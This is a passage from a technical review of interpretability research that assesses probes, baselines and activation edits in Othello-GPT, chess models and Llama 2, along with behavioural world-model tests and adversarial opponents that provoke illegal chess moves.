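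The score is negative partly because Garg allowed nonlinear predictors for the floor but used a linear probe. With linear predictors throughout, the floor in the absolute encoding falls to 0.76 and U rises to −0.07. Conditional probing gave a consistent result. Adding the activations to the record of who placed each disc changed accuracy by −0.001 in the absolute encoding and by 0.18 in the relative one. The safest conclusion is that a linear probe for black and white recovers nothing beyond the placement of discs.

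Garg's nonlinear probe in the absolute encoding recovered only 45% of the headroom, while the 98.3% accuracy that Li and colleagues report is equivalent to about 92% by the same formula. Garg trained on about 4,700 positions per square, far fewer than the earlier studies, and calls the probe scores lower bounds. The comparison suggests that a shortage of data, rather than a weakness in the original result, explains much of the difference, though it is rough because more training data might also raise the floor.

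### Coordinates and labels that the text gives away

Garg also computed floors for the places that Gurnee and Tegmark used to test Llama 2. The restricted information was the spelling of each place's name, represented as counts of two- to four-letter sequences, with no language model involved. The ceiling is unknown, so Garg set it to 1, which can lower a positive U but cannot raise it.

| Names | Floor from spelling | Probe R², 7B and 70B models | U, 7B and 70B models |
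|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 and 0.91 | 0.70 and 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 and 0.86 | 0.63 and 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 and 0.36 | −0.17 and 0.04 |

An R² of 0.61 is surprisingly high for spelling alone, but place names often reflect the local language, and some prompts named the state, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". For the world and the US, the probes still close most of the gap between the floor and a perfect score, so the models evidently contain more information about these locations than the names do. In New York City, where names often contain boroughs and numbers, the larger model's score is within the floor's margin of error (0.29 to 0.37) and the smaller model's is below it. The published scores therefore give no good evidence that Llama 2 has a map of the city.

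The baseline for a probe's accuracy can depend on how researchers split the data, as it does for probes that classify statements as true or false. For statements about which of two numbers is larger, a classifier that sees only letters and words gets 99% right on held-out statements of the same kind, so a probe trained and tested on them shows almost nothing about the model. Training on number comparisons and testing on Spanish–English translations is much more informative, because the text classifier then gets 49%, which is chance, while the published probes for two Llama 2 models get 97%.

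U becomes unreliable when the floor is close to the ceiling. Garg examined probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama 2's activations, using conversations in which language models played users with those attributes. Word and letter counts alone predicted the attributes with an accuracy of 0.92 to 0.98. One age probe scored 0.96 against a floor of 0.98, and this two-point difference gives U = −0.78. In such cases it is more sensible to compare the raw scores, which here show that these conversations cannot establish whether the model represents its users.

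### A perfect probe that reads vocabulary

In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case of a confound. They trained probes on Chameleon-7B, a text-and-image model, to tell a spatial task from a logical one. The spatial task asks whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, and the logical task asks for the value of an expression made of "True", "False", "and" and "or". With 250 examples of each task, the probes were 100% accurate at all 32 layers.

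Zhang and colleagues attribute the perfect scores to vocabulary, since one task contains words such as "left" and "forward" and the other does not. The scores therefore do not show that the model represents spatial reasoning differently from logic. In another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, projecting the activations onto a single random direction was enough to tell the tasks apart 82.5% of the time on average. High selectivity does not establish that a representation encodes the target property, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* says it does. The probe for these two tasks would also be highly selective, because it could not predict random labels for new prompts.

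To remove the confound, Zhang and colleagues used only the spatial task and had a program follow the steps in each prompt. They then trained probes to predict whether the endpoint was ahead of or behind the start. Across ten models, the probes were right 82.5% to 90.4% of the time, compared with 67% for always giving the more common answer.

This is a much better test, but it may still have a milder form of the same problem. In eight of the ten models, the probes worked best at the first layer, before the network had done much computation. A prompt with many steps forward probably ends ahead of the start, so a probe could score fairly well by detecting which direction words appear. A word-count baseline would show how much of the score this explains, but Zhang and colleagues do not report one.

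### Leakage and the choice of layer

Leakage occurs when the test data contain near-copies of the training data. Li and colleagues split their data at random, so two positions one move apart could end up on opposite sides of the split. Most squares are the same in both, and a flexible probe could score well by memorising the position it was trained on. But Nanda and colleagues tested the same kind of nonlinear probe on separate games and got 98.7% accuracy, slightly more than the 98.3% of Li and colleagues. Leakage therefore does not explain the original result.

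The right unit to hold out depends on the dataset and is not always a game. The New York City data keep locations in the same complex in the same split, and the data for songs, films and books do the same with each creator's works. The spelling baseline for release dates was only 0.16, perhaps because clues learned from one creator's titles do not help with another's.

Choosing the best layer after seeing the test scores also inflates results. In the endpoint experiment, only 126 prompts ended ahead of or behind the start. On 126 examples, the measured accuracy of a probe with a true accuracy of 67% would typically vary by about 4 points. The best of 32 such probes would score about 76% on average if their errors were independent. Errors at neighbouring layers are usually similar, so the real effect is smaller. Zhang and colleagues report the best layer for eight of their models, but even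 the lowest score, 82.5%, is too high for layer selection alone to explain. Garg avoided the problem by choosing the layer on one set of games and scoring it once on another.

### Information that the network may not use

Zhang and colleagues found their highest endpoint score, 90.4%, in Emu3, which answered only 12% to 18% of the same prompts correctly. They conclude that Emu3 encodes the endpoint but fails to use it. They may be right, but the prompts are yes-or-no questions, and guessing would get about half of them right. Emu3's much lower score suggests that it often gave no usable answer, so the score is weak evidence about how the model uses the endpoint.

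Better baselines would not show whether a network uses the information a probe finds, because they compare probe scores only with other probe scores. Suppose someone added 128 numbers to Othello-GPT's residual stream, had a middle layer write the correct board into them, and made sure that no later part of the network read them. A linear probe on these numbers would easily outscore a probe on a randomised network. It would need few bits to describe the board, and it would close the whole gap between perfect accuracy and the accuracy of a baseline that uses only the record of who placed each disc. But deleting the numbers would not change any of the network's predicted moves.

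## Editing the decoded state to test whether the model uses it

To test whether Othello-GPT uses the decoded board, researchers give it a list of moves and edit its activations partway through the run so that the probe decodes a different board. The remaining layers then run on the edited activations, with the list of moves unchanged. If the network uses the board, it should predict the moves that are legal on the edited board, including some that are illegal on the real one.

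### Flipping a disc in Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 positions, changing one disc in each. They held the weights of their nonlinear probe fixed and adjusted the activation x in several steps:

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here L is the cross-entropy loss between the probe's output p(x) and the altered board B′, and α is the step size. Each step moves x in the direction that most quickly brings p(x) closer to B′.

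To score an edit, they counted the legal moves on the altered board and took that many of the network's top predictions. The number of errors is the number of illegal moves among these predictions plus the number of legal moves missing from them. If eight moves are legal and the network's top eight predictions include seven of them, there are two errors, one illegal move and one missing legal move.

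The average fell from 2.68 errors without an edit to 0.12 with one. Since errors come in pairs, the top predictions must have been entirely correct in at least 94% of positions. On another 1,000 boards, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No legal game can reach these boards, so this second result is harder to explain by memorised links between lists of moves and legal replies.

Li and colleagues edited only the activations at the latest move, and they got the best results by repeating the edit at five layers, from the fourth to the last. In one example, the probe's output returned to the original colour one layer after the first edit. The activations at earlier moves still reflect the real board, and attention heads can copy that information to the latest move.

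### Adding one vector per layer

Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient steps with a single addition at each layer:

x′ = x + αw

Here w is the linear probe's weight vector for the desired state of a square (mine, yours or empty), and α sets the size of the edit. The table gives the average number of errors per position.

| Edit | No edit | Nonlinear probe, gradient steps | Linear probe, vector addition |
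|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The simpler method works at least as well. This supports the relative encoding, because the same vectors used to read the board can also be used to change it. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) also reports near-perfect results with simple edits along probe directions. A researcher can in principle change several squares at once by adding their vectors, as *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* does with its own probes.

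The results for flipped discs make it unlikely that the edit forces the output directly, even though a vector is added at every layer, including the last. At a given layer, the vector for "D4 is mine" is the same in every game, but the moves it should make legal depend on the discs around D4. A vector that only raised the scores of certain moves would raise the same moves on every board and would usually be wrong. To get nearly all the legal moves right across 1,000 positions, the later layers must combine the edited square with the rest of the board.

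Edits still worked in the second half of the game, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. They worked less well for the separate feature that marks which discs the latest move flipped. Subtracting that feature's vector for one flipped disc reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

Editing a single layer shows whether the information there affects the output. Hazineh and colleagues edited the activations after one possible move in a game so that the probe decoded the board that a different move would have produced. In the middle layers of their eight-layer network, this made the predictions resemble those for the other move, especially early in the game. In the last two layers it had no effect, although the probe's accuracy there was 99.5%, presumably because the network had already finished using the board. The layer where a probe is most accurate may therefore be one where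 the information no longer affects the output.

Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, found that Othello-GPT changed its predictions only when they edited enough layers. They suggest that later layers may use information written before the edit, or may undo the edit.

### Removing pieces in chess models

Karvonen tested the chess models by deleting a piece from the decoded board state. In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen found a piece that the model was about to move, subtracted the probe's vector for that piece on its square, and sampled five new moves. The table gives the percentage of those moves that were legal.

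| Model | Altered board, no edit | Altered board, with edit | Real board, with edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 41.0 | 90.4 | 81.8 |
| 16 layers | 40.5 | 92.0 | 85.4 |

The rise from about 41% to over 90% is weaker evidence than it looks. The unedited models did badly on the altered board mainly because they kept moving the deleted piece. An edit that only discouraged moves from that piece's square would also raise the score, even if the model still treated the square as occupied.

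The last column is more informative. After the edit, 14.6% of the larger model's moves were illegal on the real board, but 8.0% were illegal on the altered one. At least 6.6% of its moves were therefore legal on the altered board only because the piece was gone, such as moving a queen to the square where a pawn had stood. Without an edit, 0.1% of the model's moves were illegal on the real board. The edit evidently opened the square to other pieces in at least some positions. As a side effect, the probe then read the positions of other pawns less clearly.

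Karvonen also edited the decoded skill of the player. The skill vector came either from the probe's weights or from subtracting the average activation in 2,000 games by weak players from the average in 2,000 games by strong ones. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding a skill vector raised the larger model's win rate against a weak version of Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 5.9%. The increase is the better evidence, because many kinds of damage could make a model play worse. In games from the normal starting position, adding the vector raised the win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%.

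Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, tested deletions on a larger scale. They trained a 12-layer model on 94 million online games and compared several edits of the same size:

x′ = x + η ‖LayerNorm(x)‖ u/‖u‖

The edit vector u is divided by its own length, then multiplied by η and the length of the normalised activation, so that the edit is always a fixed fraction η of that length. The study used η = 0.5 because much smaller edits did almost nothing and edits ten times as large made the model produce nonsense. It added up the probability that the model gave to legal moves instead of sampling moves.

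The unedited model put 99.7% of its probability on legal moves for the real board but only 41.0% on legal moves for the altered board. The probe edit raised the second figure to 88.8%. Edits with random vectors of the same length left the model's top choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, compared with 0.05% for the probe edit. The effect therefore depends on the direction of the edit and not just its size.

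This score has the same weakness as Karvonen's. The model puts about 60% of its probability on its most likely move, so if it only stopped moving the deleted piece and kept the relative probabilities of its other moves, nearly all of its remaining probability would be on legal moves. One example from Davis and colleagues avoids this problem. After White's pawn moves to e4 and Black's to d5, the model gives 75.8% of its probability to capturing on d5. They edited Black's pawns so that the decoded board had pawns on d7 and e5, as if Black had played e5 instead. White's pawn on e4 then has no legal move, and the probability of moving it became negligible, although the edit did not change the e4 square. The model gave 76% to moving the pawn on d2. A systematic test of this kind would be much stronger evidence than the average over deletions.

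Davis and colleagues also tried edits based on sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. These edits scored only slightly above the 41% scored with no edit. They suggest that the autoencoders split the activations into parts that are useful for reconstruction but do not match pieces and squares.

These successes do not extend to all chess models. Balogh and Jelasity concluded, partly by comparing gradients, that the decoded board played no causal role in most of their models.

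### Using one game's probe to edit another

Chawla and colleagues' experiments with networks trained on two games at once suggest that an edit can work even if the probe has not found the exact direction in which the network stores the board. For standard Othello and the variant that deletes captured discs, the directions of the two games' probes had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.67. Yet vectors from the standard probe changed the predicted moves in the variant almost as accurately as vectors from the variant's own probe.

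This could happen if both games share one true direction and each probe finds it with an unrelated error of the same size. A cosine similarity of 0.67 between the probes would then mean that each has a similarity of √0.67 = 0.82 with the true direction. An edit along either probe would apply 82% of its length in the true direction, which may be enough if the edit is larger than necessary. Chawla and colleagues added their vectors at all eight layers and acknowledge that this may have been more than was needed.

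A successful edit therefore shows that the probe direction overlaps with something the network uses enough for the edit to work, but not that the two are identical. Weaker edits at fewer layers would better test how closely they match, because a badly aligned vector should stop working before a well-aligned one.

Chawla and colleagues ran a different test on the networks trained on standard Othello and a version with scrambled tokens. They fitted a single rotation from activations in one game to activations in the other, pooling all layers and positions. They then fed the network moves in standard notation, rotated its activations at one layer, and checked whether it predicted the corresponding moves in scrambled notation. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing evenly among all moves, the score rose from −2.9 without the rotation to nearly 1 with it, at every layer except the last.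 Later layers can evidently continue from the rotated activations as if the game had been in scrambled notation. However, the rotation changes the whole activation, so this result does not isolate the board from everything else the network encodes.

### Edits that work through an unused path

An edit can also succeed by creating a signal that the network does not normally use. For example, a very large vector can push an activation outside the range that occurs on real inputs, where later layers may respond in unusual ways. Karvonen's largest skill edits made the model output illegal moves and random characters. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, found that edits to a chess model should get exponentially smaller as the input gets longer to keep its outputs valid.

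Even a small edit can have this problem, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show for an edit called subspace patching. It takes the component of one activation along a direction v and replaces it with the component from another run:

x_B′ = x_B + ((x_A − x_B)·v) v

Here x_A and x_B are the activations in the two runs, and v has length 1. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden numbers:

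h = (x, 0, x)
y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

Only the third hidden number carries information from the input to the output. The first varies with the input but cannot affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose the network runs on x = 1, so that h = (1, 0, 1), and we replace the component of h along (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the one from a run on x = 5. The hidden numbers become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2×2 + 1 = 5. Replacing the network's stored value of x with 5 would also give this output, but the third number, which stores that value, is still 1. The edit instead used variation in the disconnected first number to activate the dormant second one.

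The sum h₁ + h₂ equals x on every input, so it is a perfect linear probe for x in this network. Adding the probe's vector (1, 1, 0) raises the output by 2, again without changing h₃, the number that normally carries the signal.

Makelov and colleagues found what they consider a real case in GPT-2 Small. The model should answer "Mary" when it completes a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone. It relies partly on the order of the names. The researchers searched for directions that would make the model answer as if the order were reversed, then measured how much each edit reduced its preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100% means the model now prefers the wrong name.

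| Where the direction lies | Patching the direction | Patching only its connected part |
|---|---|---|
| Inside an MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Most of the effect inside the MLP disappeared when Makelov and colleagues discarded the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output. Replacing the whole MLP activation did not reduce the preference. An MLP is especially prone to this problem because it compresses 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output. They argue that edits to the residual stream are safer.

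In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and see such effects as ordinary facts about representations spread over many numbers. They also argue that the test for an illusion rejects good directions. In the three-number network, everyone agrees that the third number carries the signal, but if one keeps only the part of its direction that affects the output, the edit from 1 to 5 gives an output of 1.8.

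That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, makes the output 5 again. The same is true of the supposedly illusory direction, so the test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues say the distinction is artificial in their example, because rotating the hidden numbers makes the two directions swap roles.

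Wu and colleagues make a better point about GPT-2, where the MLP edit changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases and the residual stream edit changed it in 74.8%. They interpret the MLP result as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so halving the model's preference for an answer can matter even if the answer stays the same. Both positions are reasonable, but neither shows that the MLP direction is good evidence of how the model normally represents the order of names.

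The Othello edits carry less risk of finding a dormant path, because they act on the residual stream and the probes were not trained on the edits' effect on the output. The example of h₁ + h₂ shows that some risk remains.

### Removing information from activations

Instead of changing a decoded property, researchers can delete it and measure how much worse the model does. In 2020, Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection for this purpose. It trains a linear probe with weights w and removes the component that the probe reads:

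x′ = x − (x·w)w/‖w‖²

Iterative nullspace projection removes a property from a model's activations by training a linear probe for it, deleting the directions the probe uses, and repeating until no linear probe beats guessing. Yanai Elazar and colleagues used this method in "amnesic probing", which deletes a grammatical property from BERT's activations and tests how well BERT still predicts words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. The main result, as Tiwari and colleagues summarise it, is that how well a probe reads a property need not correlate with how much the model depends on it.

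In 2022, Abhinav Kumar, Chenhao Tan and Amit Sharma proved that using a probe to remove a concept can fail even when the features that encode the concept are enough to classify every example. The probe is still likely to put weight on other features, because this can widen the gap between the two classes. Deleting the probe's direction then damages those other features and leaves some of the concept in place.

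Suppose, for example, that the sign of an activation's first number gives the concept and the second number is an unrelated feature. The first number alone classifies all four activations below, but the linear boundary with the widest gap between the two classes weights both numbers equally.

| Activation | Concept | After deleting the probe's direction | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Yes | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) |
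| (3, −1) | Yes | (2, −2) | (1, −1) |
| (−1, −1) | No | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
| (−3, 1) | No | (−2, 2) | (−1, 1) |

Deleting the probe's direction leaves the concept readable in two of the four activations and erases the unrelated feature in the other two. A second round would delete the only remaining direction and set every activation to zero. If the model did worse after this, that would not show that it uses the concept, because the unrelated feature would be gone too.

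The last column uses LEACE, a method that Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023. For a concept with two classes, it computes

x′ = x − (w·(x − μ)) d

μ is the average activation, d is the difference between the averages of the two classes, and w holds the weights of a least-squares probe, scaled so that w·d = 1. The method uses w to calculate how much to remove, then subtracts that amount along d. In the example, w weights both numbers equally, but d points only along the first, so the edit changes only the first number. Both classes end up with the same two activations, so no probe can tell the classes apart.

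In general, LEACE guarantees only that no linear probe can beat a constant guess, and it makes the smallest average change that achieves this. A later layer might still recover the concept nonlinearly. If the two classes also differ on average in some other feature, such as sentence length, LEACE removes that difference too. It therefore solves the problem of incomplete removal for linear probes, but it cannot guarantee what Harding's test requires, that the edit affects only the intended concept.

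The difference between w and d also matters for edits that change a property. The best direction for reading a concept is not always the best for changing it, because a probe's weights also have to cancel out other features that vary among the examples. This may help explain why average activations worked much more reliably than probe weights when Savietto and colleagues tried to change the colour that image models reported.

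Removing the decoded information is usually a weaker test than editing it, because the only expected result is that the model will do worse, which almost any damage can cause. If the model uses the decoded board state, flipping a disc in that state should make it predict a particular new set of legal moves.

### Signals that are decodable but do not control behaviour

Several studies from 2026 found a clear signal but failed to control the model with it. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied the realisation effect, in which people take different risks depending on whether earlier gains and losses are settled or only on paper. They subtracted the average activation for "on paper" prompts from the average for "settled" prompts at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. The resulting direction separated the two kinds of prompt in new examples.

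They then added the direction while the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change was zero at every strength. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs when they pushed towards "settled", but also by 12 when they pushed towards "on paper". If the direction controlled the choice, the two pushes should have moved the wager in opposite directions.

The experiment shows that this direction does not control the wager, but the model may still use the distinction when it wagers. When Walsh and Barkett prompted the model to classify each outcome as settled or not, pushing towards "settled" raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14.0% to 19.8%, so the edit barely changed even its explicit answers. They also edited only one layer, at the last token, and in Othello-GPT the next layer could undo an edit to the one before.

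Chawla and colleagues found a clearer case in networks trained on two games. In one pair of games, the same moves can be legal under both sets of rules but lead to different boards. Probes identified the more likely game with about 90% accuracy at layers 5 to 8. Adding the direction for one game at layer 5 made the network follow that game's rules more closely, but adding it at layers 6 to 8 had little effect. The information was still present after it had stopped affecting the output, as with the board in the last two layers of the network that Hazineh and colleagues tested.

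A probe may also give most of its weight to features that have little effect on the model's answers. When Tiwari and colleagues removed features that only their truth probe weighted heavily, the probe's reading shifted by 24%, but few of the model's answers changed. Removing features that the model's output was also sensitive to shifted the probe's reading by only 5% but changed many more answers. Of 800 answers, 86 changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, so these features affect the model's tendency to answer "True", which is different from its ability to judge what is true.

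*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* tested whether a chess model with 270 million parameters uses a representation of pins, in which a piece cannot move without exposing its king to attack. A linear probe identified pins much better than several baselines, and an edit along the pin direction changed the model's estimate of who was winning. But the edit failed a stricter control, because an edit of the same size along the direction for a broader concept, that a king and a long-range piece are in line, had a larger effect. The two directions were nearly at right angles, so overlap between them does not explain this. The pin edit also rarely changed the model's recommended move.

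### What each result allows one to conclude

A successful edit shows that activations along the edited direction can affect the output. It shows that the network uses the decoded property only if the output also changes in the specific way that property implies. The flipped discs in Othello-GPT meet this standard, because the correct new moves depend on the whole board. The deleted chess pieces meet it only in part, because avoiding one square would explain most of the improvement. Neither result shows that the probe's direction is exactly the one the network uses, or that the network uses it in every kind of position.

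A failed edit shows only that this change, at this layer, position and strength, did not have the expected effect. The network may have restored the information from elsewhere, or the edit may have come too late or used a direction that works poorly for changing the property. A failed edit is stronger evidence that the network does not use the property if the same edit succeeds on another task that clearly depends on that property. Walsh and Barkett's edit lacks that support because it hardly changed the model's answer to the most direct question.

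How much a missing control edit matters depends on how specific the prediction was. Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues compared their edits with no edit and did not report results for random vectors of the same size. This is a minor gap, because a random vector would be very unlikely to produce the exact set of legal moves on an altered board. But many unrelated edits could change a model's estimate of who is winning, so without a control we cannot attribute that effect to the named concept. The pin experiment shows that the control should be an edit to a related concept and not just a random vector.

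## Testing behaviour against the decoded state

Researchers can also check whether a network's predictions fit the true position without editing its activations. If a network predicted moves from the position alone, it would predict the same continuations after any two move sequences that lead to the same position. In Othello, the sequences C4, C3, D3 and D3, C3, C4 produce the same board with White to move, so the same continuations are legal after both.

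### Compression and distinction

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) builds two tests on this idea. The compression test checks whether a model accepts the same continuations after two move sequences that lead to the same position. The distinction test checks whether it accepts different continuations after sequences that lead to different positions. In Othello, for example, White can reply C3 if Black opens with C4, but not if Black opens with F5.

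The tests use long continuations because checking only the next move can miss serious failures. Suppose two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the whole grid is full. A model that gives every column a probability of one-seventh represents nothing about the grid, yet its next move is legal in over 99% of states because it can make an illegal move only once a column is full.

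A model accepts a move if it gives the move a probability above 1%. The compression test for Othello then has four steps:

1. Pick a board that two different games reach.
2. Sample 30 complete continuations from the model after the first list of moves, using only moves that it accepts.
3. Check whether the model also accepts every move in them after the second list.
4. Score the pair 1 if all 30 pass and 0 if any fails, then average over many boards.

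The distinction test uses continuations that are legal after one move list but not after another. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model accepts after the first list and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of all continuations the model treats this way that are in fact legal after only the first list.

### Random and championship games

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to the two versions of Othello-GPT that Li and colleagues had trained.

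| Training games | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random games behaves almost exactly as if it had an accurate record of the position. The network trained on championship games fails the compression test on almost every board, although about 95% of its top predictions in ordinary games are legal.

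The score of zero exaggerates the problem because the 1% cutoff suits one network much better than the other. In random games every legal move is equally likely, so a well-trained network usually gives each one a probability far above 1%. Experts rarely play bad moves, so the championship network might give a legal but bad move a probability of 1.2% after one list and 0.8% after the other. One such difference anywhere in 30 long continuations fails the pair.

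A second experiment avoids the cutoff. The network plays a game by choosing the move it rates most likely at each turn, but the researchers occasionally replace its choice with a random legal move, which they call a detour. The table gives the percentage of games in which every move is legal.

| Chance of a detour at each move | 0% | 1% | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 100 | 66 | 5 | 1 |
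| Random | 100 | 99 | 97 | 97 |

With a 1% chance of a detour at each move, about 45% of 60-move games would contain at least one, and 34% of the championship network's games became illegal. A single unexpected move therefore seems to lead to an illegal move in most of the games where it occurs. This is much stronger evidence that the championship network depends on familiar play than the compression score is.

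The random training set was well over a hundred times larger than the expert set, so the comparison does not establish that random games teach the rules better. Results from Yuan and Søgaard suggest that size accounts for much of the difference in ordinary tests. Their models without prior training on text made illegal top predictions 14% to 21% of the time after training on 200,000 random games, compared with 4% to 6% after training on the smaller championship set. However, each model was tested on the kind of games it was trained on, and expert games are more predictable.

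The kind of data also seems to matter. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. A model trained on 2.9 million shortest routes scored 0.10 on compression. A larger model trained on 31 million slightly varied routes did no better, scoring 0.05. A model trained on 91 million random walks scored 0.50.

These models also show that a network can behave incoherently even when a probe scores well. A linear probe on the last layer identified the current intersection 91% to 99% of the time, and nearly all of the models' next turns were valid. Yet even the random-walk model often accepted a continuation after one route to an intersection and rejected the same continuation after another route there. It passed every time when the test considered only the next turn.

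### Learning new tasks from the position

A network might play by the rules without using the position for anything else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this by training networks further on new tasks. They gave each Othello board a random label of 0 or 1, trained a network on 100 labelled lists of moves, and looked at its answers for other lists. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels.

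The first score measures how consistently a network gives the same answer to lists of moves that lead to the same board. The second measures how much its answers differ between boards. On both, 1 is perfect and 0 means the answers carry no information about the board. "Pretrained" networks had first learned to predict Othello moves, while the others started from random weights.

| Network | Same board, from scratch | Same board, pretrained | Different boards, from scratch | Different boards, pretrained |
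|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

The transformer's top predictions in Othello were legal 99.9% of the time, but pretraining did not make it more consistent on identical boards and made it worse at telling different ones apart. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks do not use the board as the basis for new tasks.

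The scores for different boards are weak evidence for this. A network that represents the board square by square should have similar activations for two boards that differ in one disc. It would then give them similar answers after only 100 examples, and the test would count this as a failure. The scores for identical boards are stronger evidence, because a network that relied only on the board would have to score 1. But activations also carry information about the order of the moves, and 100 random labels do not show that the order is irrelevant.

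Pretraining clearly helped on more natural tasks. The table gives the transformer's accuracy in per cent on three questions about the board.

| Task | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more discs | 75.4 | 95.6 |
| Whether Black has more discs in the top or bottom half | 85.5 | 96.5 |
| Whether Black has more discs on the edge | 96.7 | 99.6 |

Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better scores on random labels also do better on these tasks, with correlations of up to 0.97. But they combine the two scores into one ratio and give the correlations without a sign. The correlation for accuracy on the edge task, recomputed from the published figures, is −0.96, so networks with a higher ratio did worse. Much of this correlation comes from one network, the RNN, which was trained from scratch and has an extreme ratio. The figures therefore do not support the claim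 that the scores predict success on new tasks.

The study also suggests that the networks may recover only as much of the board as they need to predict the next move. The pretrained transformer separated boards with different legal moves better (0.63) than boards with the same legal moves (0.46), and the other four networks showed the same pattern. When the researchers trained a Mamba network to output the whole board, the boards it got wrong often still had the right set of legal moves. However, boards with the same legal moves probably have more discs in common, and this similarity could explain part of the first result.

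### An opponent that provokes illegal moves

The tests so far sample positions at random. Balogh and Jelasity instead searched for positions where a chess model fails. They trained 24 models with 12 layers each, one for every combination of six sets of games and four training methods. Three sets contained random games, and the other three were one each of high-quality games, games by the chess program Stockfish, and human games from Lichess. They trained each model to predict either the next token or the full distribution of legal moves, with or without a board probe trained alongside it.

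The opponent played White and made only legal moves. For each legal move, it computed the probability of the model's most likely illegal reply, then played the move that made this probability highest. Each model played 1,000 games, which began with ten moves from that model's training data. The opponent succeeded if the model ever made an illegal move or wrongly declared the game over.

It succeeded in at least 97% of games against all 12 models trained on random games. A variant that adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies succeeded in over 90% of games against 20 of the 24 models. The table shows the results for ordinary next-token training, in per cent.

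| Training games | Legal moves in ordinary games | Success of random legal moves | Success of the variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 96.34 | 95.4 | 100.0 |
| Random, 2 million | 99.14 | 85.4 | 99.9 |
| Random, 10 million | 99.86 | 67.3 | 99.4 |
| High-quality, 500,000 | 96.40 | 82.3 | 100.0 |
| Stockfish, 8 million | 99.77 | 14.9 | 64.4 |
| Lichess, 16 million | 99.85 | 10.7 | 48.1 |

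A model can make legal moves 99.86% of the time and still lose to this opponent in nearly every game. An error rate of 0.14% is about one illegal move in 700 positions. The original attack on this model lasted about 50 moves on average, so White had some 25 turns. With around 30 legal moves per turn, White would examine about 750 positions and could expect to find an error even if errors were spread at random. The attack proves that the model sometimes breaks the rules, but its success rate does not measure how often the model gets the position wrong.

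Two further details make the success rates harder to interpret. No training game was longer than 150 moves, and many of the models trained on large datasets, especially those that learned the distribution of legal moves, failed mainly after move 150. Those failures show that the models depend on the length of the input, which an abstract record of the board would not, but they are weak evidence about positions within the first 150 moves. Also, about half the successes of the original attack against the next-token model trained on 10 million random games were false endings, which break the rules but are weaker evidence of how the model represents the positions of the pieces.

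Models trained on large sets of human or Stockfish games look more robust than those trained on random games, the reverse of the result for Othello. Balogh and Jelasity suspect this is because these models concentrate their probability on a few good moves and stay close to familiar positions. The original attack's success rate against the next-token Lichess model rose from about 39% to 67% when games began with 20 random moves outside the training data, and to 86% with 60. Much of the apparent advantage of human games therefore depends on starting from human play, as it did for the championship Othello network.

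The results also held for another architecture and when the models did not always choose the most likely move. Errors were even easier to induce in another 24 models with the Llama architecture, and sampling among the top four tokens generally made the models less reliable.

### Errors in the probe and errors in the move

Balogh and Jelasity also tested whether illegal moves come from errors in the decoded board. They fitted a linear probe to the last layer of each model. A second opponent chose legal moves to make this probe as inaccurate as possible. If the model relied on the decoded board, this should have been a strong attack.

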